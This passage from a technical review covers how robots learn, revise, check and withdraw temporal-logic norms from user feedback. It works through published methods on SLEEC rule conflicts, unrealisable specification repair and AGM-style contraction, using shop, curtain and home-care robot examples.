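The two approaches also differ in how much they get from a bare "no". When the researchers replaced the comments with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again, accuracy fell from 44 to 17.5 percent with the three-billion-parameter model and from 98 to 88 percent with a much stronger one. A language model played the user in this comparison. For Roy and Huang's program, a bare "no" about a well-chosen trace is enough, because the program works out which formulas the answer rules out. A robot could combine the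 methods by having a language model suggest exceptions from what the user says and then choosing distinguishing traces to decide between them, but none of these papers tests that combination.

### Revising a norm from labelled records

A company or a city may want to correct a norm using many past cases instead of questioning one person. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, study conditional norms, which consist of a condition that activates the norm, a state it then prohibits, and a deadline that ends the prohibition. In the shop, picking up an item could activate a norm that prohibits leaving until the person pays or puts the item back. LTL can express when such a norm is violated.

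The input is a set of traces, each labelled good or bad. A correct norm is violated on every bad trace and on no good one. Minimal revision means finding a correct norm as close as possible to the old one. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave the measure of distance open, but their example is the number of alternatives added to or removed from the norm's three parts. By that measure, adding "an assistant offers it" to the deadline would be a change of one.

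They prove that the problem is NP-complete. Testing a proposed norm against the records is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from traces that show that some event is an exception but not which one. Suppose a customer picks up an item, an assistant nods, a light flashes, a bell rings, and the customer leaves without paying. If the label is "good", at least one of the three events in between must have ended the prohibition, but the trace doesn't show which. Other traces can show that two particular events cannot both be deadlines. Finding a deadline that satisfies all these constraints is the same as solving 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle. Revision is at least as hard, because if the allowed change is large enough, revising a norm amounts to finding one from scratch.

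Some records of accepted and rejected sequences cannot be matched by any set of conditional norms. For example, no such set can allow the sequence s₁, s₂, s₃ and forbid s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃. If s₁ is the act of taking a free sample, this is the rule "one sample each". LTL can express the rule as G (take → X G ¬take), so the limitation comes from the three-part format of conditional norms. A robot that stored its norms in this format could not record a complaint about a second sample.

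Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, give up on the perfect revision and look for a better norm in a reasonable time. Their program can weaken a norm so that it prohibits less, strengthen it so that it prohibits more, or alter it in both ways at once. To permit free samples, it could weaken the shop norm in any of three places:

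- narrow the condition to picking up an item that has a price
- narrow the prohibited state to leaving with an item that has a price
- widen the deadline so that an assistant's offer also ends the prohibition

For each part, the program builds candidates from propositions that were true at the relevant points in the recorded traces. To weaken the condition, for example, it looks at the moments that activated the norm in traces that went on to violate it. It tries only a limited number of combinations, because n propositions can form up to 2ⁿ. It then picks the norm that classifies the most traces correctly, even if another candidate would change the original norm less.

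The test used a simulated highway where the norms set speed limits and safety distances. A formula labelled each journey good or bad based on the vehicle's emissions and travel time. The revised norms separated good journeys from bad ones significantly more accurately than the original norms. The program may still find no improvement, because it skips most combinations and sometimes no better norm exists. Because the labels came from a formula and not from people who thought a norm was unfair, the method finds norms that serve a goal, but people may not accept those norms.

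### When the person's verdict is wrong

Suppose the user misunderstands the question about the unattended basket and answers no, although she thinks anyone may help themselves. The robot drops "free" and settles on "free and staff present". It will not ask about the basket again, because every remaining candidate formula classifies it the same way. Roy and Huang's algorithm has this weakness because each question separates two formulas that fit all the earlier labels, so one of them always fits the new label too. A wrong label therefore never produces a contradiction, and the algorithm finishes with a formula that fits every label, including the wrong one.

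In Roy and Huang's tests on unrestricted traces, the program asked for about 16 labels per run. If a person mislabelled 5 percent of traces at random, 56 percent of runs of that length would include at least one wrong label. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, would reduce this to about 11 percent, but the person would have to answer roughly 34 questions. Repetition helps only with slips, because someone who has misunderstood what "taking" means will give the same wrong answer each time.

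The robot could repeat a question only when a wrong answer would do significant harm. If she wrongly rejects the unattended basket, the robot just misses some free lens cleaner, but if she wrongly accepts the cloth, it starts to shoplift.

Random tests at the end of the search give some protection against accepting a wrong formula. Roy and Huang show that if 60 random traces all agree with the final formula, one can be 95 percent confident that it misjudges at most 5 percent of traces drawn in the same way. They also ran 60 random traces against the wrong formulas that their three-rival shortcut had produced. These tests exposed all 44 errors on unrestricted traces but only 3 of 135 in the environments. Most of the wrong formulas differed from the target only on traces that random behaviour almost never produces. A norm about theft could easily have this problem, since a robot that shops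 at random will seldom find an unpaid item, an open door and an absent assistant together.

CEDAR guards against wrong answers from its language model but not from people. To decide whether two histories are equivalent, the program compares the model's answers for many possible continuations. If the model is wrong with probability η, independently each time, its answers for two equivalent histories will differ with probability 2η(1 − η), or 18 percent when η is 0.1. The program treats histories as different only if the answers differ clearly more often than that. A person's counterexample overrides the model's answer without any such check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong counterexample can teach the wrong rule, and that the model and the person may share a misreading that neither can correct. Because one author supplied all 17 counterexamples, the study can't measure how often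 two people would have disagreed.

Approving a restatement is no safer in principle, though experts who reviewed 634 formulas that the closed-loop translator's procedure had accepted judged only five of them wrong.

Dell'Anna and colleagues assume the labels are correct, but their program would tolerate a few wrong ones because it picks the norm with the fewest errors, even if some remain. For the same reason, it can ignore one valid complaint among many ordinary trips, which can also happen when a robot learns weights from behaviour. The robot could give complaints more weight, but mistaken complaints would then count for more too.

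It would help to keep the verdicts and record who gave each one and which formulas it removed. If the user later asks why the robot walked past an unattended basket, the robot can point to her earlier answer. If she takes that answer back, the robot can restore the formulas that only this answer had excluded, which makes "free" a candidate again.

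## Checking the revised rules for conflicts

A repaired norm can fit every verdict the user has given and still make the robot's rules impossible to follow together. Suppose the hospital user tells the delivery robot to bring medicines within ten minutes of a request, and an older rule forbids it to drive across a wet floor. Both rules are sensible, but a mopped floor takes twenty minutes to dry. If someone asks for a medicine just after the cleaners have finished, and there is no other way to the ward, the robot has to break one of the two rules.

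Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner would still choose an action, because it suspends whichever norm has the lower violation cost. But the user would not know that one of her rules lapses after every mopping. The system could warn her if it checked for conflicts when the rules changed.

The most developed checks are for SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Lawyers, ethicists, doctors, engineers and other stakeholders write these rules for a particular robot or program, so none of them are learned by an agent. A solver could check learned formulas in the same way, but nobody seems to have tried.

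### Rules with deadlines and exceptions

A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that within so many minutes, unless some condition holds". Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use this one for a robot that helps people dress:

when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

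Capitalised words are events, and the others are measures, which the robot can read at any time. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a longer version in English, in which the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. It then refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The last condition that holds determines what the robot does, so it opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. Some earlier translations read each "unless" as a plain "or", which leads to logical inconsistencies when there are several.

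Feng and colleagues remove the "unless" by moving the condition to the front: "when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes". Written this way, the longer rule would become three: open the curtain if she is neither undressed nor distressed, refuse and explain if she is undressed but not distressed, and open it if she is distressed.

### A conflict that depends on the minute

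Suppose someone adds the rule "when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes". When a dressed user asks, the robot now has to open the curtains within 30 minutes and also keep them closed for 40. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict, because the only traces that satisfy both rules are those on which no dressed user ever asks. A program that only tested whether all the rules can be satisfied together would therefore miss the conflict. It has to test them again with the added fact that a dressed user asks.

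A situational conflict arises only after particular events. The published example has these two rules:

- when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
- when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

The ban keeps the curtains closed when a dressed user asks for them to be open. That makes little sense as a norm, but it shows the timing clearly. Someone calls support at minute 1, so the robot has to open the curtains by minute 41. They are still closed at minute 11, when the user asks for them to be open. The ban then lasts until minute 41, which leaves the robot no time to open them. An earlier request would have left it some time.

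| The user asks at minute | Ban ends at minute | Curtains due by minute | Time left to open them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 41 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 41 | 1 minute |
| 11 | 41 | 41 | None |
| 25 | 55 | 41 | None |

The robot could have avoided this by opening the curtains in the first ten minutes. Feng and colleagues still count it as a conflict, because they define a conflict as any dead end the robot can reach without having broken a rule.

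Opening the curtains early does not always work either. If the user asks at minute 0 and again at minute 20, the two bans together run until minute 50. If someone calls support at minute 5, the robot has to open the curtains by minute 45, but it is banned from doing so the whole time. Either ban alone would have left it some time. Bans from two different rules can combine in the same way, so checking rules in pairs is not enough. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool that compares rules in pairs and another, built by Feng and colleagues, that analyses the whole set together.

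### From the rule to the diagnosis

Feng and colleagues' program first translates each rule into first-order logic. The curtain rule requires that for every request at time t from a user who is not underdressed, there is an opening at some time s with t ≤ s ≤ t + 30. The added ban forbids, for every request at time t, an opening at any s with t ≤ s ≤ t + 40. The program adds the fact that a user who is not underdressed makes a request, and a solver looks for a trace that fits all three statements. From the request and the first rule, it derives an opening within 30 minutes. The ban excludes that opening, which proves that no such trace exists. The program follows the proof backwards to find the events, conditions and deadlines it relied on, and highlights those parts in the original rules.

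The program checks for situational conflicts in two rounds. First, the solver searches for a past in which the robot has broken no rule, but a rule that now applies requires something that another rule blocks. Then, starting from that past, the solver proves that the rules cannot all hold from there on. The user sees the events that lead to the conflict and the clauses that clash. In one printed diagnosis, a patient falls and the robot calls support at the same moment. The display lists both events and the values of the measures, marks "ProvideCompanionship" as blocked, and shows the rule that requires companionship after a fall next to the rule that forbids it after a call for support.

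The search misses situational conflicts in which nothing is yet blocked when the rule starts to apply, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds none.

The program also looks for unwanted consequences of rules that don't contradict each other. Suppose the robot has to call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It can always obey both rules, but it then has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, and the stakeholders may have wanted it to stay for at least 30. The program can test for this only if someone states that wish as a formula. In the same way, stakeholders can describe a harm and check whether the rules still permit it.

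### How the tools did in tests

Feng and colleagues split their team into one group that built the method and another that wrote and judged the rules. The second group consisted of an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including a care robot, a drone that treats tree diseases and a system that monitors drivers' attention. They reviewed the rules by hand, then ran the program, which took less than a minute for each system.

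| Problem | Judged real | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Rules that defeat the system's purpose | 2 | 0 |
| Rules that permit a harm the stakeholders described | 38 | 6 |

The manual review probably explains why there were no vacuous conflicts, but it missed all 20 situational ones. Each of these involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 measures had particular values. Few readers would think of those circumstances. The hardest discussions were about the permitted harms, because the stakeholders had to decide whether each one really was a harm. One example was letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

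Of the changes the stakeholders made to fix the problems, 60 percent added a rule, 23 percent refined one, 10 percent deleted one and 7 percent merged some. Since most fixes add a rule, the program has to check the set again after each fix. The stakeholders found the diagnoses helpful, but they also co-wrote the paper, and there was no control group. They asked for suggestions on how to resolve conflicts, which the program did not offer.

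*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso et al., 2025) reports what eight stakeholders found difficult about the program. They had to guess where they had made typing errors, because the program did not check their syntax. The diagnoses also listed every measure at every moment, an average of 25 per system, when only a few mattered. The number of rules is again 233, so this is probably the same collection.

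The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one situational conflict with the old display and a different one with the new. All four were faster with the new display, but this could also be because the conflicts differed or because the new version autocompleted their typing. On the care robot's conflict, the doctor took 1.50 minutes with the old display, while the two people using the new one took 2.36 and 2.42. With four people, such personal differences can easily hide the display's effect or be mistaken for it.

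Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to explain the output of the tool that compares pairs of rules. In their example, one rule requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call when the emergency level is low. The tool's raw counterexample lists the fall, the emergency level twice, and the word "tock" for each unit of time that passes. Given this list, the rules, their formal meaning and a description of the robot, the language model describes the scenario in English, classifies the problem and suggests two ways to fix it.

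Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired one rule set with the language model's help and then a different one without it. They had 25 minutes per rule set.

| Rule set | Help from a language model | Problems fixed | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Care robot | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
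| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

The result is promising, but both groups used the model first, so tiredness may have slowed them in the second task. They also had trouble with the syntax of some suggestions. More importantly for norms, the test counted a conflict as fixed once the rules were consistent. In the example about falls, the experts could permit the call at low emergency levels or stop requiring it at those levels. Either change would count as a success, but the two would make the robot treat a person with a minor fall in opposite ways.

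### When the environment can prevent compliance

A set of rules is unrealisable if no strategy guarantees that the robot obeys all of them whatever its environment does, where the environment is everything the robot does not control, including people. In the curtain example, a user who keeps asking can stop the robot from ever obeying the rule about support.

Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, explain this with an arbiter, a program that decides which of two users may access a shared resource. Let r₁ and r₂ mean that a user requests access, g₁ and g₂ that the arbiter grants it, and a that the resource is available. The arbiter has three rules:

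- G (r₁ → F g₁)
- G (r₂ → F g₂)
- G (¬a → (¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂))

The arbiter must eventually grant every request, and must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. These rules do not contradict each other, and the arbiter can usually obey both. But if a user makes a request and the resource never becomes available again, the arbiter has to break one of them. A plan for the environment that forces the arbiter to break a rule, whatever strategy it follows, is called a counterstrategy. It serves as the counterexample here, but it is a strategy rather than a single trace, because the environment may need to respond to what the arbiter does.

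To repair such a set, one can weaken a guarantee (something the robot must do) or strengthen an assumption about the environment. Formally, the specification is A → G, where A is the assumptions and G the guarantees (not the operator "always"). For the arbiter, adding the assumption that the resource keeps becoming available, GF a, is enough. Another published repair replaces the third rule with G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), so that the arbiter never grants access to both users at once.

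Both repairs are logically valid, but their consequences differ greatly. Suppose the resource is a medicine cupboard that the pharmacist has closed. The first repair keeps the ban on opening it, but someone has to check that the pharmacist will reopen it. The second repair lets the arbiter open it anyway, but only for one person at a time.

Assumptions can also release a robot from its norms. Brizzio and colleagues' program starts its search with several standard assumptions, including that the environment's signals are never all true at once. If a specification depends on this assumption and the signals are all true even once, A is false from then on, so A → G is true whatever the robot does and none of its norms constrain it.

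### Counting how much a repair changes

Brizzio and colleagues' program, AuRUS, looks for repairs by mutating and recombining the formulas. It scores each result on three things: whether it is realisable, how many subformulas it shares with the original, and how many traces it shares with it. The last of these matters because a single added "not" changes little text but can reverse a rule. Let #(S, k) be the number of traces of length k that satisfy the specification S. The similarity between S and its repair S′ is

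½ × [#(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S′, k)].

The first fraction is the share of the old behaviour that the repair keeps, and the second is the share of the new behaviour that was already allowed.

Exact counting is too slow for large specifications, so AuRUS estimates the count by turning the formula into an automaton and counting its paths with matrix multiplication. For G (p → X q) and traces of length four, the estimate is 108, while the exact count is 351. The estimate is good enough for comparing candidates, which is its purpose here.

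The measure works for any two formulas, so it also applies to the shopping robot's rule against leaving with unpaid items. For a single item, five propositions matter: leave, holding, bought, free and staff present. They have 32 possible combinations at each step, and rule 1 allows 28 of them. With exact counts and k = 20, the length AuRUS uses, the possible revisions score as follows.

| Revision of rule 1 | Combinations allowed per step | Similarity to rule 1 |
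|---|---|---|
| Exception for free items while staff are present | 29 | 0.75 |
| Exception for free items | 30 | 0.63 |
| Exception whenever staff are present | 30 | 0.63 |
| No rule at all | 32 | 0.53 |

The measure correctly ranks deleting the rule as the biggest change. But it gives the same score to the exception for free samples and the one that lets the robot pocket a watch in front of an assistant, because each adds one proposition and the count weights every combination equally. It also favors the narrowest exception, which is wrong if anyone may help themselves to samples.

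AuRUS found repairs for all 26 unrealisable specifications in every run. For some it found only three or four, but for the arbiter, which has three short rules, it found an average of 467. Brizzio and colleagues say that a domain expert has to decide which repairs are acceptable. An expert is unlikely to read 467 sets of formulas, but could narrow them down by judging traces that some repairs allow and others rule out, as Roy and Huang's program does with single formulas.

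### Changing the robot's skills or its deadlines

Sometimes the rules can stay as they are and the robot's abilities can change instead, as in *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022). In the paper's example, a robot that sets a table must not carry drinks over electronics. A planner that represents only where each movement starts and ends may classify a movement as compliant even though the cup passes over a laptop on the way, so the method also represents the places in between.

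If the robot's skills are not enough for a task, the program searches for a change to a skill that would make the task possible. It then tries to produce a physical movement that satisfies the new constraints and stays close to the original movement. If no movement works, the program adds that fact to its constraints and searches again. Users can restrict which parts of a skill may change. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the method on two robots, a Baxter and a Jackal.

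This is an attractive repair for a disputed norm because nobody has to give up a rule. The delivery robot, for example, might learn to reach the ward by another corridor. But it can't help with the curtains once the ban on opening them lasts through the deadline for opening them, because no skill lets a robot open curtains and keep them closed at the same time.

Other programs change only the deadlines. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a timed rule that a system no longer satisfies, for instance because a motor has worn out. A model checker finds a trace that breaks the rule, and the program changes the time limit just enough to allow that trace. The program repeats this until the system satisfies the rule or it has shown that no time limit would work. A lift that had to arrive within 30 seconds may end up with a limit of 60.

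In one test, a robot that forages for food had to return to its resting place within three time units. The program found that no limit would work, because the robot could alternate forever between scanning and approaching food. After the researchers added a battery that sends the robot back when the charge runs low, the program reached a limit of 20 time units in four rounds. Of 419 requirements the researchers examined from real projects, about three in ten had a time limit that could be weakened in this way.

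The method checks a rule against a model of one machine, not against other rules. The user also has to choose which time limit may change. The result is provably the strictest limit the machine can meet, which is different from the limit it ought to meet. In one example, a regulation requires a lung ventilator to run for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a worn-out ventilator can manage only 90, the program returns 90. An engineer can use that figure to see how far the machine falls short, but adopting it as the new rule would be a mistake.

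### Choosing among valid repairs

Calinescu and colleagues describe a conflict between two rules for a home-care robot. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds someone on the floor who does not agree to a call, it must not call for the next four minutes. Suppose the person refuses a call at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 1. The robot then has to call by minute 3, but it must not call before minute 4.

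They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which lets the robot call in time. But the ban also applies when there is no fire, so after the repair, someone who has simply slipped and says she is fine can hold off the ambulance for only one minute instead of four. The checker does not flag this, because no rule specifies how long a refusal should count. The conflict may also return if the robot registers her on the floor again every minute and she keeps refusing, because the ban restarts each time, as it did with repeated curtain requests.

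A better repair would end the ban when the alarm sounds but leave her refusal in force in ordinary falls. In temporal logic, this is ¬call U (alarm ∨ four minutes have passed), starting from her refusal. A simple exception in the SLEEC language would not achieve this, because Feng and colleagues' semantics evaluates conditions when the rule starts to apply. An exception for fires would cover an alarm that was already sounding when she fell, but not one that started a minute later.

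*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) has stakeholders negotiate such choices. It treats safety and certification as fixed, and allows trade-offs between values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness. In its example, a network of body sensors is tracking a patient outdoors when she restricts her consent. One rule now forbids the tracking and another requires it, so the controller gets stuck. The program identifies both rules, and the stakeholders decide which should give way and record their reasons.

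Sorting values into fixed and negotiable ones helps, but it would not have prevented the poor repair for the home-care robot. Fire safety would be fixed and autonomy negotiable, and letting every refusal expire after one minute would respect that order. To choose well, the user needs to know what each repair does when there is no conflict. The robot could show her one ordinary case that the repair changes, such as a fall without a fire in which it calls an ambulance just over a minute after she says no.

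## Withdrawing a rule or adding an exception without losing the rest

When a user wants to withdraw a rule rather than repair it, deleting its formula may not be enough, because the rule can still follow from those that remain. The Tufts dialogue system deletes the formula in response to "You may". Suppose the shopping robot holds three formulas. "Unpaid" means it is carrying something it has not paid for, and "receipt" means it has a receipt for everything it is carrying.

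- A: G (leave → ¬unpaid)
- B: G (leave → receipt)
- C: G (receipt → ¬unpaid)

A is a short version of rule 1, and B tells the robot not to leave without a receipt. C is the fact that the shop gives receipts only for things customers have paid for.

The user explains that the shop bills her at the end of the month, so the robot may leave with things it has not paid for. The robot deletes A and says "Okay". When she asks which rules are left, it lists B and C. On the next trip it still leaves the unpaid watch on the shelf, because B lets it leave only with a receipt and C rules out a receipt for an unpaid watch.

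Deleting B as well would free the robot to leave, but it would also let the robot leave without a receipt for things it did pay for, which nobody asked for. A better change is to weaken B to B′: G (leave → (receipt ∨ unpaid)).

| The robot leaves with | Delete A | Delete A and B | Delete A, weaken B to B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unpaid watch and no receipt | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A watch it paid for and no receipt | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

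### What a contraction has to preserve

Logicians call this kind of removal "contraction". The standard account is the AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It concerns beliefs, but the mathematics also works for norms if the traces that satisfy a set of formulas are taken to be the permitted ones instead of the possible ones.

Let Cn(X) be everything that follows from a set of formulas X, and let K be a set that already contains all its own consequences. K + φ is what follows from K and φ together, and K ÷ φ is what remains after contracting K by φ. The theory sets eight conditions on contraction.

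| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ φ = Cn(K ÷ φ) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Inclusion | K ÷ φ ⊆ K | Contraction adds nothing |
| Vacuity | If φ ∉ K, then K ÷ φ = K | If φ was not in K, nothing changes |
| Success | If φ ∉ Cn(∅), then φ ∉ K ÷ φ | φ no longer follows, unless it is a logical truth |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ | Adding φ back restores everything |
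| Extensionality | If φ ≡ ψ, then K ÷ φ = K ÷ ψ | The wording of φ makes no difference |
| Seventh | (K ÷ φ) ∩ (K ÷ ψ) ⊆ K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) | What survives removing φ and also survives removing ψ survives removing "φ and ψ" |
| Eighth | If φ ∉ K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ), then K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ K ÷ φ | If removing "φ and ψ" removes φ, whatever survives that also survives removing φ alone |

The first six conditions are usually called "basic" and the last two "supplementary". *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) also uses these terms.

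Deleting only A fails the success condition, because A still follows from B and C. Deleting both A and B fails recovery, because if the user later stated A again, the robot would still not need receipts for things it had paid for. Weakening B to B′ satisfies both conditions. If she restores A, the robot can never leave with anything unpaid, so B′ again requires a receipt every time. Recovery keeps the loss small by preventing a contraction from discarding anything unconnected with φ.

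### Contractions that no program can compute

The eight conditions allow more than one answer, and for LTL some of those answers are uncomputable. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) proved this in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* for every logic in a broad class that includes LTL. The difficulty arises because a single formula can have infinitely many different consequences. For example, G p implies that p holds now, at the next step, at the step after that and so on, and each of these statements has a different meaning.

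Klumpp and Ribeiro's running example is the belief that a man called Mauricio swims infinitely often. For every number n, this belief implies the statement "if Mauricio swims n days from now, he swims on at least two days". Each statement is false only if he swims on that day and no other, so no two of them can be false together. They showed that one can build a contraction that meets the conditions from any ordering of such a family, and that different orderings give different contractions. An infinite family has uncountably many orderings, but there are only countably many programs, so most of these contractions cannot be computed.

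Limiting what the agent can express, the usual way to make reasoning easier, does not help here. Some contractions remain uncomputable as long as the agent's beliefs have infinitely many different consequences. Others may be computable, so a designer who has checked the eight conditions still does not know whether a program can compute the contraction.

Klumpp and Ribeiro recovered computability by storing beliefs as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the machine can pass through certain marked states infinitely often while reading it. The agent believes whatever is true of every trace the machine accepts. To give up φ, a program chooses some traces on which φ is false, builds an automaton for them and merges it with the old one. Merging is always computable, so the contraction is computable exactly when the choice of traces is.

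For example, suppose the agent has to give up "Mauricio swims infinitely often", and chooses the traces on which he swims today but eventually stops for good. After the merger, it no longer holds that belief, but it still believes that he will swim at some point, since he does so on both the old traces and the new ones. It also keeps the odder belief that from some day on, each swim is followed by another within two days, which is true on the new traces because the swims eventually stop.

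### Choosing what to give up

The choice usually comes from a preference relation, which ranks traces by how plausible they are. The program admits the most plausible traces on which φ is false. In a follow-up from June 2026, Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constructive Preference Relations*, asked whether a program can check that a given relation is safe to use. The relation has to meet two conditions:

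- **Mirroring.** If the relation does not rank two traces against each other, any trace it prefers to one of them it also prefers to the other.
- **Maximal cut.** For every formula that the agent could be asked to give up, there is at least one most preferred trace on which the formula is false.

A program can check mirroring, though the time may grow exponentially. But no program can check maximal cut, the condition that guarantees success, for every relation. The proof turns the steps of a simple computer into preferences, so that each configuration of its memory ranks below the next. The relation then lacks a most preferred trace exactly when the computer can run forever, which is known to be undecidable. A search will eventually detect any relation that violates maximal cut, but it may never confirm one that satisfies it. No catalogue of safe relations can therefore be complete. Gaißer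 and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the problem stays undecidable for relations already known to satisfy mirroring.

They also proved that every relation satisfying both conditions is a ranking, which sorts traces into levels and puts the levels in order. They then gave four constructions that are safe by design:

- **Lists of ranks.** Someone divides all traces into a finite number of levels, for instance with a formula for each.
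- **The sooner, the better.** A trace ranks higher the earlier some chosen formula becomes true.
- **Distance.** A trace ranks higher the closer it is to what the agent already believes. The program compares it with a trace that fits those beliefs, counts the propositions that differ at each step and takes the largest count.
- **Hierarchies.** One ranking decides, and a second breaks its ties.

These are rankings of plausibility, and they can give strange results for norms. Suppose the robot holds only A, and uses a "sooner, the better" ranking that prefers traces on which it soon stops leaving with unpaid things. If the user withdraws A, the most preferred traces that violate A are those on which the robot leaves with something unpaid at the first step and never again. The contraction satisfies all eight conditions, but the robot still believes that it must never leave with anything unpaid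 from the second step onwards, so the withdrawal has lifted the norm only for the first step.

Ranking by distance errs in the other direction. Rules A, B and C forbid four of the eight combinations of leave, unpaid and receipt. Each forbidden combination is one change away from a permitted one, so the ranking does not separate small breaches from large ones. When the user withdraws A, the robot admits every trace on which it leaves at least once with something unpaid, whatever else happens on that trace. A robot that carried one unpaid watch out could ignore receipts from then on, and again all eight conditions hold.

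A list of ranks gives the right result if its top level contains the traces that satisfy B′ and C, but whoever wrote that list would already have decided what should happen when A is withdrawn. Gaißer and colleagues conclude that preferences have to be designed for each application. For a disputed norm, the natural source of those preferences is the person who disputes it.

### What this means for a finite list of rules

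The robots in this line of work store a short list of formulas, and Klumpp and Ribeiro's results show that such a list sometimes cannot express the outcome of a contraction. For example, no finite list of LTL formulas can express a care robot's norm to check on a patient every second day, whatever it does on the days between, but a small automaton can. A robot that used automata could follow the outcome but, as with CEDAR, could not always cite it.

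If the ranking is a finite list of levels, each defined by a formula, the outcome does fit in a list. Let R be the highest level that contains a trace violating A. The contracted rules are then

(A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (¬A ∧ R).

When R is "B′ and C", this simplifies to B′ ∧ C, which the robot can still explain. Without a simplification, the robot would have to tell the user that either all three of its old rules hold forever, or the first one fails at some point and something else holds. After several disputes, nobody could understand such a rule. AGM theory also does not handle weights, and the distance ranking does not apply when the rules, taken as plain statements, contradict each other.

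Any system with a finite list of formulas can check whether deleting A changed anything. A solver tests whether the remaining formulas can all be true while A is false. If they cannot, A still follows from them. The robot could then show the user B and C, explain that together they still forbid the same thing, and ask which one to give up. She would probably keep C, because it is a fact about receipts. This check does not find the smallest change automatically, but it would stop the robot from saying "Okay" to a deletion that does nothing.

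### Exceptions that leave the old rule standing

The alternative is to leave the old rule unchanged and record the objection beside it. SocialBot, the dialogue agent described earlier, does this by keeping all of a user's statements and working out what they allow each time someone asks.

Olson and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a woman named Karli. She first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she lets the agent tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she says the agent must share her health conditions with them. Both later statements are narrower than the first, so each adds an exception, and the agent still has to keep her records from everyone else.

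If she had said the same things in a different order, the result could have been different.

| Two statements | Permission first | Prohibition first |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records; you may tell my husband my prescriptions | Nobody hears anything | Only her husband hears, and only about prescriptions |
| You may share my medical records; do not tell my husband my prescriptions | Everything except prescriptions to her husband | The same |
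| You may share my medical records; do not upset my husband | Everything, unless sharing it upsets him | The same |

Among the three rows, order matters only in the first, where the permission is narrower than the prohibition. It also matters when two statements are equally broad, and then the later one wins. Letting the prohibition win in the other two rows protects privacy but makes old prohibitions hard to lift. If Karli once told the agent not to mention prescriptions to her husband, saying later "you may share all my medical records" does not lift that ban. She has to remember the ban and give a permission no broader than it. If she instead adds a general ban because of nosy colleagues, her children lose access too.

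These precedence rules also settle the dispute about receipts. The user's permission covers leaving with something unpaid. By C, anyone who does that also leaves without a full receipt, so the permission is both narrower and later than B and creates an exception to it. The robot still needs a receipt whenever it has paid for everything, as B′ requires. Nobody has to supply a ranking, because breadth and order determine which norm takes precedence.

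But the agent has to know C. Otherwise, the permission only partly overlaps with B, so B takes precedence and the robot stays in the shop. That mistake is cautious, but missing knowledge can also cause harm. If Karli allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later forbids it to share her medical records, an agent that does not know prescriptions are medical records will keep telling him. Olson and colleagues list this dependence on background knowledge among the limits of their method.

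The method also treats "you must" as "you may". Karli's instruction about her children lifts the ban but does not prompt the agent to tell them anything, because the norms only block plans that the agent has already chosen. The method would have to be extended to handle an exception that replaces one duty with another, as when a robot refuses to open the curtains and has to explain why.

### Matters nobody has mentioned

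Olson and colleagues offer two defaults for actions that no statement covers. Prohibitive closure forbids an action unless the user has permitted it, and permissive closure allows an action unless she has forbidden it. They suggest prohibitive closure for sensitive actions such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones such as walking or sitting. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure, so it answers "Sorry I can't say" when someone asks about a preference that its owner has not permitted it to share with them.

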